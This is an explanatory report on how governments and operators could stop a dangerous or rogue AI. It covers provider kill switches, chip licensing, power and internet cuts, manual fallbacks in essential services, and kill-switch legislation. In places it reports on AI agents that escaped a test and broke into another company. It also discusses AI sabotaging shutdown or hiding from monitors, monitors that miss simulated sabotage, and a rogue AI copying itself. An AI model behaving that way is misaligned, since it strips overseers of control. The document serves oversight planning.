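A single switch can be worth having even if it isn't enough. Anthropic showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening. That would be useful if a model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, or if criminals were using it for an attack that other models could not support. Perez objects to relying on that switch alone, but he proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at each place where that is possible, including the model service.

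Maintaining the ability to stop a model is important. Anthropic's stop worked, but nobody seems to have planned for one that had to cut off only some users. A provider could test its stop, as chemical plants test theirs, by suspending a model for a few willing customers. It would also need an up-to-date list of every copy of the model it runs, which OpenAI apparently lacked in July.

All of this applies only while the model stays on its developer's computers, because the developer cannot suspend copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those in the July incident. The owner of the computer running such a copy would decide whether to stop it. If the owner refused or nobody could find them, the remaining options would be to block the computer's connections or cut off its power.

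## Cutting off data centres, power or the internet as a last resort

An AI system needs computers, electricity and usually a network, so cutting these off can stop a system whose owner refuses to switch it off. This is fairly simple if the system runs in one known building. If copies have spread across thousands of machines, the cut would have to be broad enough to take down essential services too, and it might still miss some copies.

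*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what governments would need to halt dangerous AI. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such a halt. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working without a current licence. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, assesses what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a *rogue AI*, meaning one that acts outside human control in ways nobody intended.

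The table runs from the narrowest measure to the broadest, and its times are rough.

| Measure | What it would stop | How fast | Who could order it | Essential services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting a known data centre | Every model running there | Minutes to hours | The owner, or a government with the legal power | Those that use its computers |
| Refusing chip licences | AI chips that need a licence | As licences expire | The licensing authority | Those that use the chips |
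| Regional power cut | Computers without backup power, then the rest as fuel runs out | Seconds to days | Grid operators or a government | Nearly all in the region |
| Internet shutdown | Contact between copies, but not the copies themselves | Up to a day or more | Many companies and governments together | Many, including payments and traffic control |
| Electromagnetic pulse | An unknown share of electronics | Moments | A state with nuclear weapons | Power, communications and whatever depends on them |

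### Known buildings and licensed chips

Barnett and colleagues call shutting down AI in data centres "relatively technically straightforward". Finding the right data centre may be harder. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to realise they were investigating the same agents. A register of AI chips and their locations would shorten the search. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting sites, and they want international tracking to begin soon because delay will make tracking harder.

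If the owner cooperates, staff can switch off only the machines that run the dangerous model. Cutting off the whole building would also stop any hospital or payment system that used its computers.

A government or an international regulator could stop a licensed chip without anyone entering the building. It would issue licences and renew them periodically, and could stop a chip by refusing the next renewal (Knight, 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*). The regulator might also refuse to let a company deploy a model that had not passed a safety test. CNAS intended the scheme for chips in data centres, and argued that it requires neither secret monitoring nor "back doors".

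The speed of the stop depends on how long licences last. Suppose each one lasts 30 days and renewal dates fall evenly through the month. If the regulator stops renewing them, the share of chips still running after *t* days is

1 − t/30

After a week, 77% of the chips would still be running. With one-hour licences, every chip would stop within an hour, but an hour's breakdown at the licensing office would also stop them all, and a strike by its staff could do the same. A water company that relied on those chips might reasonably worry more about losing its licences than about a rogue AI.

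The technology is unfinished. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that existing chips with some fairly common security features might support a basic version within a year, through an update to their built-in software. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave controls built into chips their lowest readiness rating, reserved for ideas without a working prototype. Both could be right, because a basic version need not withstand a determined attack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that versions of the technology exist, but that CNAS thinks they need hardening. Countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them, because chips without it would keep running.

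### What a regional power cut would cost

Vermeer's assessment excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres. But Vermeer suggests that authorities who can identify their targets might prefer to cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region rather than use an electromagnetic pulse.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 gives an idea of the harm that cutting power could do. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, attributes the accident to several interacting faults in voltage control. Voltage in Spain rose too high and generators disconnected, which pushed it up further. Spain lost its main lines to France and Morocco 24 seconds after the first large disconnection. Automatic defences cut off some customers to save the grid, but could not stop a collapse caused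 by high voltage.

A blackout in Spain and Portugal cut power to about 60 million people, according to *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). Trains, lifts, traffic lights and card payments stopped immediately (Beck Peccoz, 2025, *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*). Mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four, although GSMA, the mobile industry's association, found that the share of users without service rose sharply within 30 minutes and reached about 12% on the worst-affected operator after two hours. Backup generators then ran short of fuel because petrol stations had no power and tankers could not get through the traffic.

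Officials reported eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout, but the full toll was probably higher. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) estimated that Spain had about 167 more deaths than expected over the three days starting with the blackout, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal, or in either country over the whole week. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The weather was mild, so the same blackout in a heatwave might have killed more people.

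The blackout had much less effect on the computers an AI would need. Hohlfeld reports in *When the Lights Went Out* that traffic at four large internet exchange points fell by 33% to 70% within minutes, as millions of people went offline. But the core routers and data centres largely kept working on batteries and generators. Hours later, the generators at one major data centre began to fail, which disrupted global internet routing more than the blackout had.

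Spain's transmission grid was restored in about 16 hours after the worst European blackout in over twenty years. A Microsoft data centre with its full 48 hours of backup fuel could have run throughout, so a government trying to stop it by cutting grid power alone would have to keep the region dark for about three times as long. A power cut would immediately stop desktop computers in people's homes, so it could reach some copies of the AI that a data-centre shutdown would miss.

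### Starting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it, and they normally take it from the grid. A *black start* begins with a plant that can start without the grid, such as a hydroelectric station with its own batteries or a small generator. The restart then goes roughly like this:

1. The plant starts and energises a nearby line.
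2. Operators use that line to start other plants, and connect some customers so that supply and demand stay in balance.
3. The result is an *island*, a small grid that runs alone. Operators enlarge it step by step, because connecting too many customers at once can shut it down again.
4. When two islands are running in step with each other, operators join them.

ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describes how the two countries began restoring power in different ways. Spain first drew power from its neighbours and then added black starts, while Portugal began with two black-start plants and later got help from Spain. The times below are in Spanish time, and several come from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

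| Time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:33 p.m. | Power fails across mainland Spain and Portugal. |
| 1:30 p.m. | A line from France to Catalonia is live again. |
| 3:30 p.m. | Eight islands are running in Spain. |
| 11 p.m. | Spain is meeting about half of its demand. |
| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's transmission grid is fully back. |
| 4 a.m. | Spain's transmission grid is fully back. |
| 7 a.m. | Spain is meeting more than 99% of its demand. |

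France supplied up to 2,000 megawatts and Morocco 900. Spain had lost 25,638 megawatts of demand, so its neighbours could cover

2,900 ÷ 25,638 ≈ 11%

of it. That was enough to get other plants started, but a deliberate cut that included France would have removed most of this help. Portugal shows that a country can begin without its neighbours, though its grid is much smaller.

heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* calls the recovery a masterstroke for an outage of this size, but it did not go smoothly. Some black-start units failed to start, and several grid companies had trouble communicating with one another and with large customers. The four Spanish nuclear reactors that had been running shut down safely but could not help with the restart. Emergency generators ran their cooling systems, so anyone who planned a longer cut would have to make sure that those generators did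 not run out of fuel.

Authorities could prepare for a deliberate cut by warning hospitals and filling fuel tanks, but a warning might also reach the AI. After the cut, they would have to keep the power off until they had dealt with the AI, whereas Spain's operators could begin restoring power immediately.

### Shutting down the internet, or using a nuclear pulse

The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and existing copies from coordinating. Vermeer thinks interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic might work for a time, but the United States would need to control many organisations at once, some of them abroad. A capable AI might also find other routes. Physically disconnecting the network is probably infeasible because it has too many redundant connections.

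Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, and people would then have to find and delete its copies without using the internet. Industrial controls, banks and public safety services also rely on the internet, so Vermeer expects severe harm unless they have prepared to work without it.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics over a wide area. Nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do without trying them. Buildings would shield many computers, while power lines might be badly damaged. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that such pulses may not be a viable option.

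### Why a broader cut can still fail

A broader cut reaches more copies, but it also leaves people less able to deal with any that survive. Suppose a rogue AI has 10,000 copies and a very broad cut stops 99% of them. If the remaining 100 double in number every day, then after a week there are

100 × 2⁷ = 12,800

The AI would have more copies than before, while the people hunting them might still lack reliable telephones. These numbers are invented, and copies could not multiply that fast without finding enough working computers. But the example shows why reaching nearly every copy may not be enough. Vermeer similarly argues that the pulse would be justified only if it harmed the AI's ability to threaten people more than people's ability to respond.

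The extreme case in Vermeer's paper assumes an AI that can function without human maintainers, which is close to what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. Before that point, a dispersed AI would depend on people to supply its power and replace its machines, which gives narrower measures more time to work.

A service's dependence on AI might also be the reason for a cut. In the 2025 blackout, Spanish operators had to manually connect some of the equipment that lowers voltage, and they did not have enough time. heise online reports that the expert panel wants automation to replace such manual steps. This is sensible because a grid can collapse in seconds, and ordinary automation can perform these steps without AI. But restarting a grid involves many quick decisions about which plants and districts to connect, so operators may eventually want AI to make them.

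To restart the grid, the AI would need a data centre with power, so the restart could not begin if the data centre's generators had run out of fuel. If the power had been cut to stop that same AI, operators might have to switch it on again to restore the power. They could avoid this by keeping a restart plan that needs only people and simple controls, and practising it with the AI switched off. Digital Substation reports that the final report on the blackout calls for mandatory black-start tests every three years. Perez separately wants essential services to have fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

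### Whether to prepare for the worst

The main argument for preparing is that nobody could organise these measures in the middle of an emergency. Barnett and colleagues fear that governments may not take the danger seriously until there is an emergency, so the tools have to exist by then. Vermeer also supports preparing, because countries acting alone would be in a weak position, while those that had planned together could respond with quick local and regional measures. They would also need to agree on what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, which simulated a White House meeting about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, a key need for participants was to identify the source.

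One objection is that a government able to switch off chips or a region's internet might use that ability against its opponents. Another is that a hacker who took over the licensing system could halt every service that relied on it. Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but think that waiting would make more intrusive measures necessary later. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) also acknowledged that controls built into chips can take undesirable forms.

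Effort spent on broad cuts could instead go to narrower ways of stopping AI, which still need a lot of work. Axios describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single AI agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials that agents use. Anthropic has monitors that look for sabotage by its own AI, but in ten trials with the same 40 simulated attacks, they never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. Barnett and colleagues also suggest stricter identity checks at cloud companies and online banks, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to rent computers.

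Narrower shutdowns seem more worth preparing for. Vermeer's doubts are about worldwide measures, so they don't apply to shutting down a known data centre. Registering AI data centres and rehearsing how to shut them down would be fairly cheap, and could stop an AI from spreading to the point where a broader cut becomes tempting. Black-start tests are worth doing anyway, because a grid is far more likely to fail by accident than to be switched off by a government to stop an AI.

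## Running food supply and electricity by hand after the computers go off

After an AI system that runs an essential service is stopped, people still have to deliver the food or electricity. Few operators would switch off their own computers to test how well they could manage without them, but cyberattacks have forced several to do so. The attacks mostly disabled ordinary business and control software, not AI. These cases are good evidence of how people cope without automation they are used to, but weaker evidence about AI, because the people who took over had already been making many of the decisions before the attacks.

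### Ukraine: hours to restore power, months by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They opened breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines, at more than 50 substations. The companies took their central control systems offline and sent engineers to operate the substations by hand. Power was back within six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

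*Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, from the American cybersecurity training institute SANS, gives details for Kyivoblenergo, one of the three power companies attacked. The company lost 30 substations from about 3:30 p.m., which left 80,000 customers without power. Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. Every customer had power again by 6:56 p.m.

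The substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, as E&E News reported in 2016, and the companies still had crews who "knew where to go". The blackout was also small, and SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates its effect on Ukraine's power system as low. Because the rest of the grid was live, the crews only had to reconnect districts to a working supply, which is much easier than restarting a grid from nothing.

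Running the network afterwards took far longer than restoring it. The attack had ruined the devices that linked the control rooms to the breakers, and more than two months later the companies were still operating the substations by hand. That can take a lot of people. If each of 50 substations needed one person there around the clock, and each person worked 40 hours a week, the companies would need

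50 × 168 ÷ 40 = 210 full-time staff.

They may have managed with far fewer by sending crews only when something needed switching, but then each switch would have had to wait for a crew to arrive.

A second attack a year later blacked out northern Kyiv and nearby areas. The national grid company's engineers switched to manual mode, began restoring power after about 30 minutes and finished in an hour and a quarter, according to Softpedia's *New power outage experienced in Ukraine due to possible hack* (2016).

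A local network that loses its control computers keeps supplying electricity until something changes its state. SANS's analyst had seen many utilities lose theirs for a time without any outage. A local network could probably survive the sudden loss of an AI operator in the same way, provided the AI had left it in good order. But a power station's output has to follow demand from moment to moment, so if an AI did that job, simpler controls would have to take over at once.

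### Why a bigger or newer grid might not manage it

The Ukrainians had returned to manual operation, but American officials thought this would be impossible in an emergency for many large US utilities because they were so thoroughly automated, according to Synack's *Documents reveal depth of anxiety over possible Russian cyberattacks on U.S. grid*. Marty Edwards, who ran the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, was less absolute, telling E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one scattered across several states.

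The time needed to restore power by hand depends heavily on the number of crews. Suppose 60 substations need a visit, and a crew takes 45 minutes to drive to one, check it and close its breakers. Ten crews would visit six each and finish in four and a half hours. If the company had cut its crews to three because the breakers normally worked by remote control, each crew would have 20 to visit, and the last customers would wait 15 hours.

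In 2016, Tom Fanning, then chief executive of the utility Southern Company, told a conference that the industry could run manually because "we used to do it". Some of the workers with that experience have presumably retired since.

### UNFI, June 2025: full warehouses and empty shelves

United Natural Foods (UNFI) is the main wholesaler to the American grocery chain Whole Foods Market and supplies more than 30,000 locations. On 5 June 2025 it discovered intruders in its computer systems and took some systems offline, which disrupted its ability to fill orders.

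A grocery wholesaler depends on software at nearly every step. When a shop sends an electronic order, the software checks it against the stock, lists what warehouse staff should pick, groups the orders into lorry loads and produces the invoices. If the software is off, the food is still in the warehouse and the drivers are still at work, but nobody knows what should go on which lorry.

UNFI turned to manual workarounds and shipped what it could. Some Whole Foods shops had bare shelves. By 26 June the company had restored its main ordering and invoicing systems, and deliveries were returning to normal. In July it told investors that the incident would reduce sales by $350 million to $400 million and net income by $50 million to $60 million, before any insurance payment.

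Those figures suggest that UNFI kept roughly four-fifths of its normal trade over the three weeks. It had sold about $8.1 billion of goods in the previous 13-week quarter, or some $620 million a week, so it would normally have sold about $1.9 billion in three weeks. The first few days must have been much worse than average, and the last few better. If some of the losses came after 26 June, UNFI kept slightly more than four-fifths during the three weeks.

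### Asahi, autumn 2025: orders by telephone and fax

The Japanese brewer Asahi was disrupted for longer. It noticed trouble on the morning of 29 September 2025 and disconnected its network about four hours later. The cause was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In Japan, Asahi could no longer take or ship orders by computer, and production stopped at many of its factories.

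Staff took orders by telephone and fax, visited customers and wrote orders down by hand. All six of the company's Japanese breweries were working again by 2 October, but getting the beer to the right customers was harder than brewing it. Convenience-store chains warned of shortages. So many customers then turned to rival brewers that those brewers had to restrict some of their own products.

In October, Asahi's beer sales were a little over 90% of their level a year earlier, food sales over 70%, and soft-drink sales only about 60%. These figures are in yen, so they measure deliveries only roughly. Beer probably did best because Asahi gave it priority and because a few products make up much of its beer sales. It is easier to process a hundred orders by hand when they are all for the same lager than when each is for a different mixture of drinks.

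Asahi's electronic ordering returned in early December, after about two months, and the company expected normal deliveries by February 2026. It also had to postpone its quarterly results, so working by hand had not replaced everything the computers did.

Both companies could prioritise, as the strikers in Northern Ireland did when they rationed petrol. An essential service would need to set its priorities beforehand. A lager shortage is an inconvenience, but a wholesaler that supplied hospitals or sold baby milk could not leave that choice to whichever clerk answered the telephone.

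### What manual fallback needs, and how it decays

| Requirement | What happens if nobody uses it |
|---|---|
| Enough people at every site | The owner cuts jobs that look idle |
| Practised skill | Experienced staff forget or leave, and new staff never learn |
| Equipment that works by hand | Old controls seize up, and replacements come without them |
| Records on paper or on separate computers | Customer lists, maps and telephone numbers go out of date |
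| Stock to cover the gap | Better software lets the owner hold less of it |

A service can have most of what it needs to run by hand and still fail. Crews cannot help if the new breakers have no handles, and a full warehouse is little use without a list of what each shop needs. People working by hand also need to talk to one another. The attack in Ukraine disrupted telephones as well as power, which made it harder for the companies to coordinate their response.

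Stock buys time, and a partial fallback makes it last longer. Let *S* be the number of days' stock a shop holds, and *f* the share of normal deliveries that still arrive. If customers buy as usual, the stock lasts

S ÷ (1 − f) days.

A shop that holds three days' stock and receives 80% of its usual deliveries runs out after 15 days. If better forecasting had led it to hold only one day's stock, it would run out after five. Individual products would run out sooner in both cases, and panic buying would empty the shelves faster still. AI that makes a supply chain more efficient may therefore shorten the time people have to replace the AI.

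Written plans also become outdated, but this is harder to notice. According to E&E News, American regulators reviewed nine utilities and found that all had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. The regulators' report still contained 102 pages of ways to improve those plans.

### Doctors who lost some skill within months

Skill can fade even in people who practise every week. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen.

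After the AI arrived, the doctors used it for some colonoscopies and not for others. The researchers compared only the colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

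The researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did get busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The study was also too short to show whether the loss would continue, level off or reverse with practice.

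The evidence that doctors lost skill after working with AI applies best to similar tasks, such as watching a screen for early signs of trouble on a grid. It applies less well to closing a breaker, which has fixed steps that a crew can follow from a checklist. The doctors still did the whole job themselves on many days, but operators who only supervised an AI would get much less practice, so their skills could fade further. Staff hired after the AI took over would never have learned to do the work by hand, so a refresher course would not be enough for them.

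### When nobody dares to use the switch

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that dependence on an AI system can weaken the ability to stop it without removing that ability. An organisation may keep the legal authority to stop the system and physical access to it, yet find stopping harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. In their view, a formal right to take the work back is not enough if people can no longer do so in practice.

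The earlier rule for pausing an agent shows how this works. A pause is worthwhile if *p*, the chance that the alarm is real, times *H*, the harm a pause would prevent, is greater than *C*, the cost of pausing. For a service, *C* depends largely on the fallback:

C = value of a day's service × days stopped × (1 − f)

where *f* is now the share of the service that the fallback delivers. Suppose that the service is worth $10 million a day, the stop lasts five days and *H* is $100 million. With a fallback that delivers 80%, *C* is $10 million, and the operator should stop whenever *p* is above 10%. If the fallback has decayed to 20%, *C* is $40 million, and *p* has to be above 40%. The switch works equally well in both cases, but in the second a sensible operator would leave the AI running through an alarm with a one-in-three chance of being real.

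UNFI and Asahi both took vital systems offline quickly, although neither had a fallback that could do the whole job. But they had intruders in their networks and could expect worse if they waited. An operator whose AI has merely started behaving oddly has a much less certain reason to stop. Waymo kept its taxis running for almost an hour after requests for help surged in San Francisco, and OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue even though stopping it would have harmed no customers. Hesitation like that would probably be worse at a waterworks with no other way to run its pumps.

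Sienicki and Sienicki do not think the outcome is inevitable. Independent fallbacks, experienced staff and practised handovers all make stopping the AI less disruptive. They also affect strikes, because workers who can run the service by hand keep some leverage over its owner, who cannot safely stop the AI without them. If those workers were on strike when the AI went wrong, the engineered shutdown would still work, but the public would lose the service.

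### Fallbacks that do not need AI

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep essential services going while AI is unavailable. Rules for each sector would set a minimum below normal service, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. The authority that can order a stop should have its own plan, so that it does not depend on the systems it may have to switch off. The American continuity rules that Perez reviewed for health care, electricity and banking cover emergencies and recovery, but none requires an organisation to be able to work without AI.

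The proposal also calls for a clearly marked manual stop on any physical equipment that an AI agent controls, which anyone present could use without a password or training. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records that the agent could not alter, and would practise restoring them. Some actions, such as large transfers or deletions, would take effect only after a delay, so that a person could cancel them. A manual stop can prevent a fire but cannot deliver water, and records are useful only to staff who know how to work from them.

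In December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, published voluntary guidance called *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology here means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions, not to let large language models make safety decisions, and to ensure that an AI failure does not disrupt critical operations. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails.

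Businesses may prefer switching to another AI model over returning to manual work. Gartner's *First Take*, from a technology consultancy, advises companies to prepare for a government shutdown of an AI supplier by making it easy to switch to another model, or to an open-source one on their own servers. That would have helped many of the customers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and it is cheaper than retraining staff. But it does not help if the substitute has the same fault, or if the authorities have halted such models generally. It also lets manual skills decay, since the company never has to use them.

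A company's fallback can depend on AI without the company knowing. Thapa and colleagues describe *shadow AI*, which staff use without approval or any record, for example to diagnose faults or write code. A company might list all its official AI systems and plan to work without them, then find that its engineers had been asking a chatbot how to fix the pumps. The surest way to find such uses is to switch everything off and see what stops working, but Thapa and colleagues note that critical services run continuously and have few opportunities for testing.

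### Paying for people and equipment that stand idle

The main objection is cost. An expert quoted by FCW (2016), a magazine about government technology, said that adding old-fashioned controls to a modern grid could be expensive, and that utilities might have to hire people to operate them, with skills that automation has made less common. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, told E&E News that returning to manual operation instead of improving cyberdefences would be "a step backward". SANS praised the Ukrainian crews but warned that running a grid without its control centre is risky.

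Thomas has a point about defences, since preventing a break-in is better than recovering from one. But an owner who has stopped an AI because they no longer trust it needs another way to run the service, and better software security won't provide that.

Not everything needs a manual backup. Three American specialists argued for putting more people and non-programmable controls only on the most vital parts of the grid. One of them remembered a man who slept at a substation and changed the settings when asked. Employing someone like him at every substation would be absurd, but employing a few dozen people at the most important ones might be affordable.

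Suppose that 40 extra staff, at $100,000 each a year, raise the fallback in the earlier example from 20% to 80%. They would cost $4 million a year and save $30 million each time the service stopped for five days, so they would pay for themselves if that happened more often than once every seven and a half years. If stops were rarer, the owner would lose money by employing them. The public might still gain, because much of the harm from an interrupted water or food supply falls on people who do not own the company. That is a reason to make a minimum service a legal duty, as Perez proposes, and it could also justify spending public money on the extra staff.

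While the AI runs the service, the staff could also do maintenance, train others and regularly take over part of the work. A utility might run one district by hand for a night each month, or a wholesaler might fill one depot's orders from paper. Staff would make mistakes, and affected customers would sometimes get worse service. But the owner would learn how much the staff could deliver by hand while it could still switch the AI back on.

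## Who may order a stop: laws on kill switches and on strikes in essential services

A service can keep running when it should stop because nobody has the right to stop it, even if it has a working switch and staff who could take over by hand. Governments have regulated strikes in essential services for more than a century, mostly by limiting who may stop work. Laws on AI are newer, and most contain no binding rule about stopping it. Where a public authority can order a halt, it can usually only suspend a service or take a product off the market. Few laws deal with a system while it is running.

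### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The table summarises the bill's text.

| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Which AI systems? | Those whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices |
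| Which companies? | Those that run such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| What must they be able to do? | Stop the system producing output, cut off its users, suspend one account or pattern of use, and shut the system down |
| Who can order a stop? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
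| Can the company appeal? | Yes, to the Secretary within 48 hours and to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| What if it disobeys? | A fine of up to $20 million a day, or up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's other rules |

The Secretary could give an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the AI down;
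- the AI does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- the AI hides what it can do, intends or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would then check that it had. As Anadolu Agency explains, the bill gives the government no access to companies' servers and creates no universal switch. The order would have to be proportionate, so a company might only have to slow the system down or disable one capability.

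Most operators of essential services would fall outside the bill. A power company that ran a downloaded model for its own use would not be offering it to anyone, so the Secretary could not order it to stop. If it used a hosted model, the order would go to the AI company. The power company would get a notice but would have no right under the bill to appeal, even if it could not run the grid without the model. An appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order, and the Secretary could take five days to answer.

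The bill is also weak on backups. When officials write the detailed rules, they must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier model, but they don't have to impose any requirement on either point.

A fine of $20 million a day matters less to a large company. It would ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, but one that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could afford to pay it for a while. The government could also take the larger company to court.

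### Would it have helped in June or July?

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill is about systems that companies offer to others. The government could argue that a test stops being structured once the agents have escaped. The bill's definition of red-teaming, one kind of test, supports that reading because it requires a controlled environment, but it does not settle the question.

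It also would not clearly have authorised the export-control order of June 2026, because officials feared what hostile users might do with Anthropic's models and no covered incident had happened. Perhaps Congress should not allow a shutdown based on fear of misuse, but a government that wanted a shutdown could still use export law.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports Lieu's argument that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". June's events support his point about process. The June order did not publicly state its legal basis, whereas the bill would require a report to Congress and provide recourse to the courts. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, reports that in August he called the bill urgent because advanced models were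 already hacking other companies without permission.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier and Lisa Klaassen warn that it is still dangerously unclear who would trigger such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. This bill names who would decide, but its triggers are much vaguer, because an AI that pursues an unintended goal counts as an incident however little harm it does. Perez makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the Secretary must wait for an incident and cannot act on imminent harm. He also notes that an order would have no time limit and no conditions for restarting the system.

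On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it isn't, someone will have to reintroduce it, but by then Lieu will be part of the leadership of a Democratic House.

### Europe, Montana and Britain

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or similar control. High-risk systems include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. Food supply is not on that list, so the Act probably wouldn't require a stop button for an AI that decides all of a food wholesaler's deliveries.

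The requirement was due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Under the EU AI Act, no public authority may press the stop button, as Perez points out. A business that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, but it relies on the provider's instructions to judge that. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but that power is separate from the stop button. The Act also doesn't define a safe state, and defining one is the hardest part for something like a power grid.

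As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required shutdown capabilities at critical infrastructure controlled by AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* quotes the original wording, under which an operator had to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators removed this requirement before they passed the bill. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires only that operators write a reasonable risk management policy, which they may do after the AI is in use. The deleted wording would have required both a shutdown switch and a manual fallback, which neither the American bill nor Article 14 does.

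In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to allow regulations that would let a minister shut down data centres, or the AI systems they use, in an emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on the amendment with Sobel, says more than ten MPs from several parties supported it (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). The amendment failed. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

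ITPro's headline refers to British firms' reliance on foreign technology. A British minister could order the shutdown of a data centre in Slough, but not of one in Virginia that ran a British water company's model. The minister could still cut the company's connection to the Virginia data centre, which would stop the AI's work at the company but leave the data centre running.

### Seven binding rules out of forty

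Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI output. Three of these deal with stopping a system while it is running.

One is a Korean law that lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency, because no agency is in charge. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can also require a suspension or recall. The third is the EU's AI Act. None of the forty covers the servers an agent runs on, the processors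 or the power supply.

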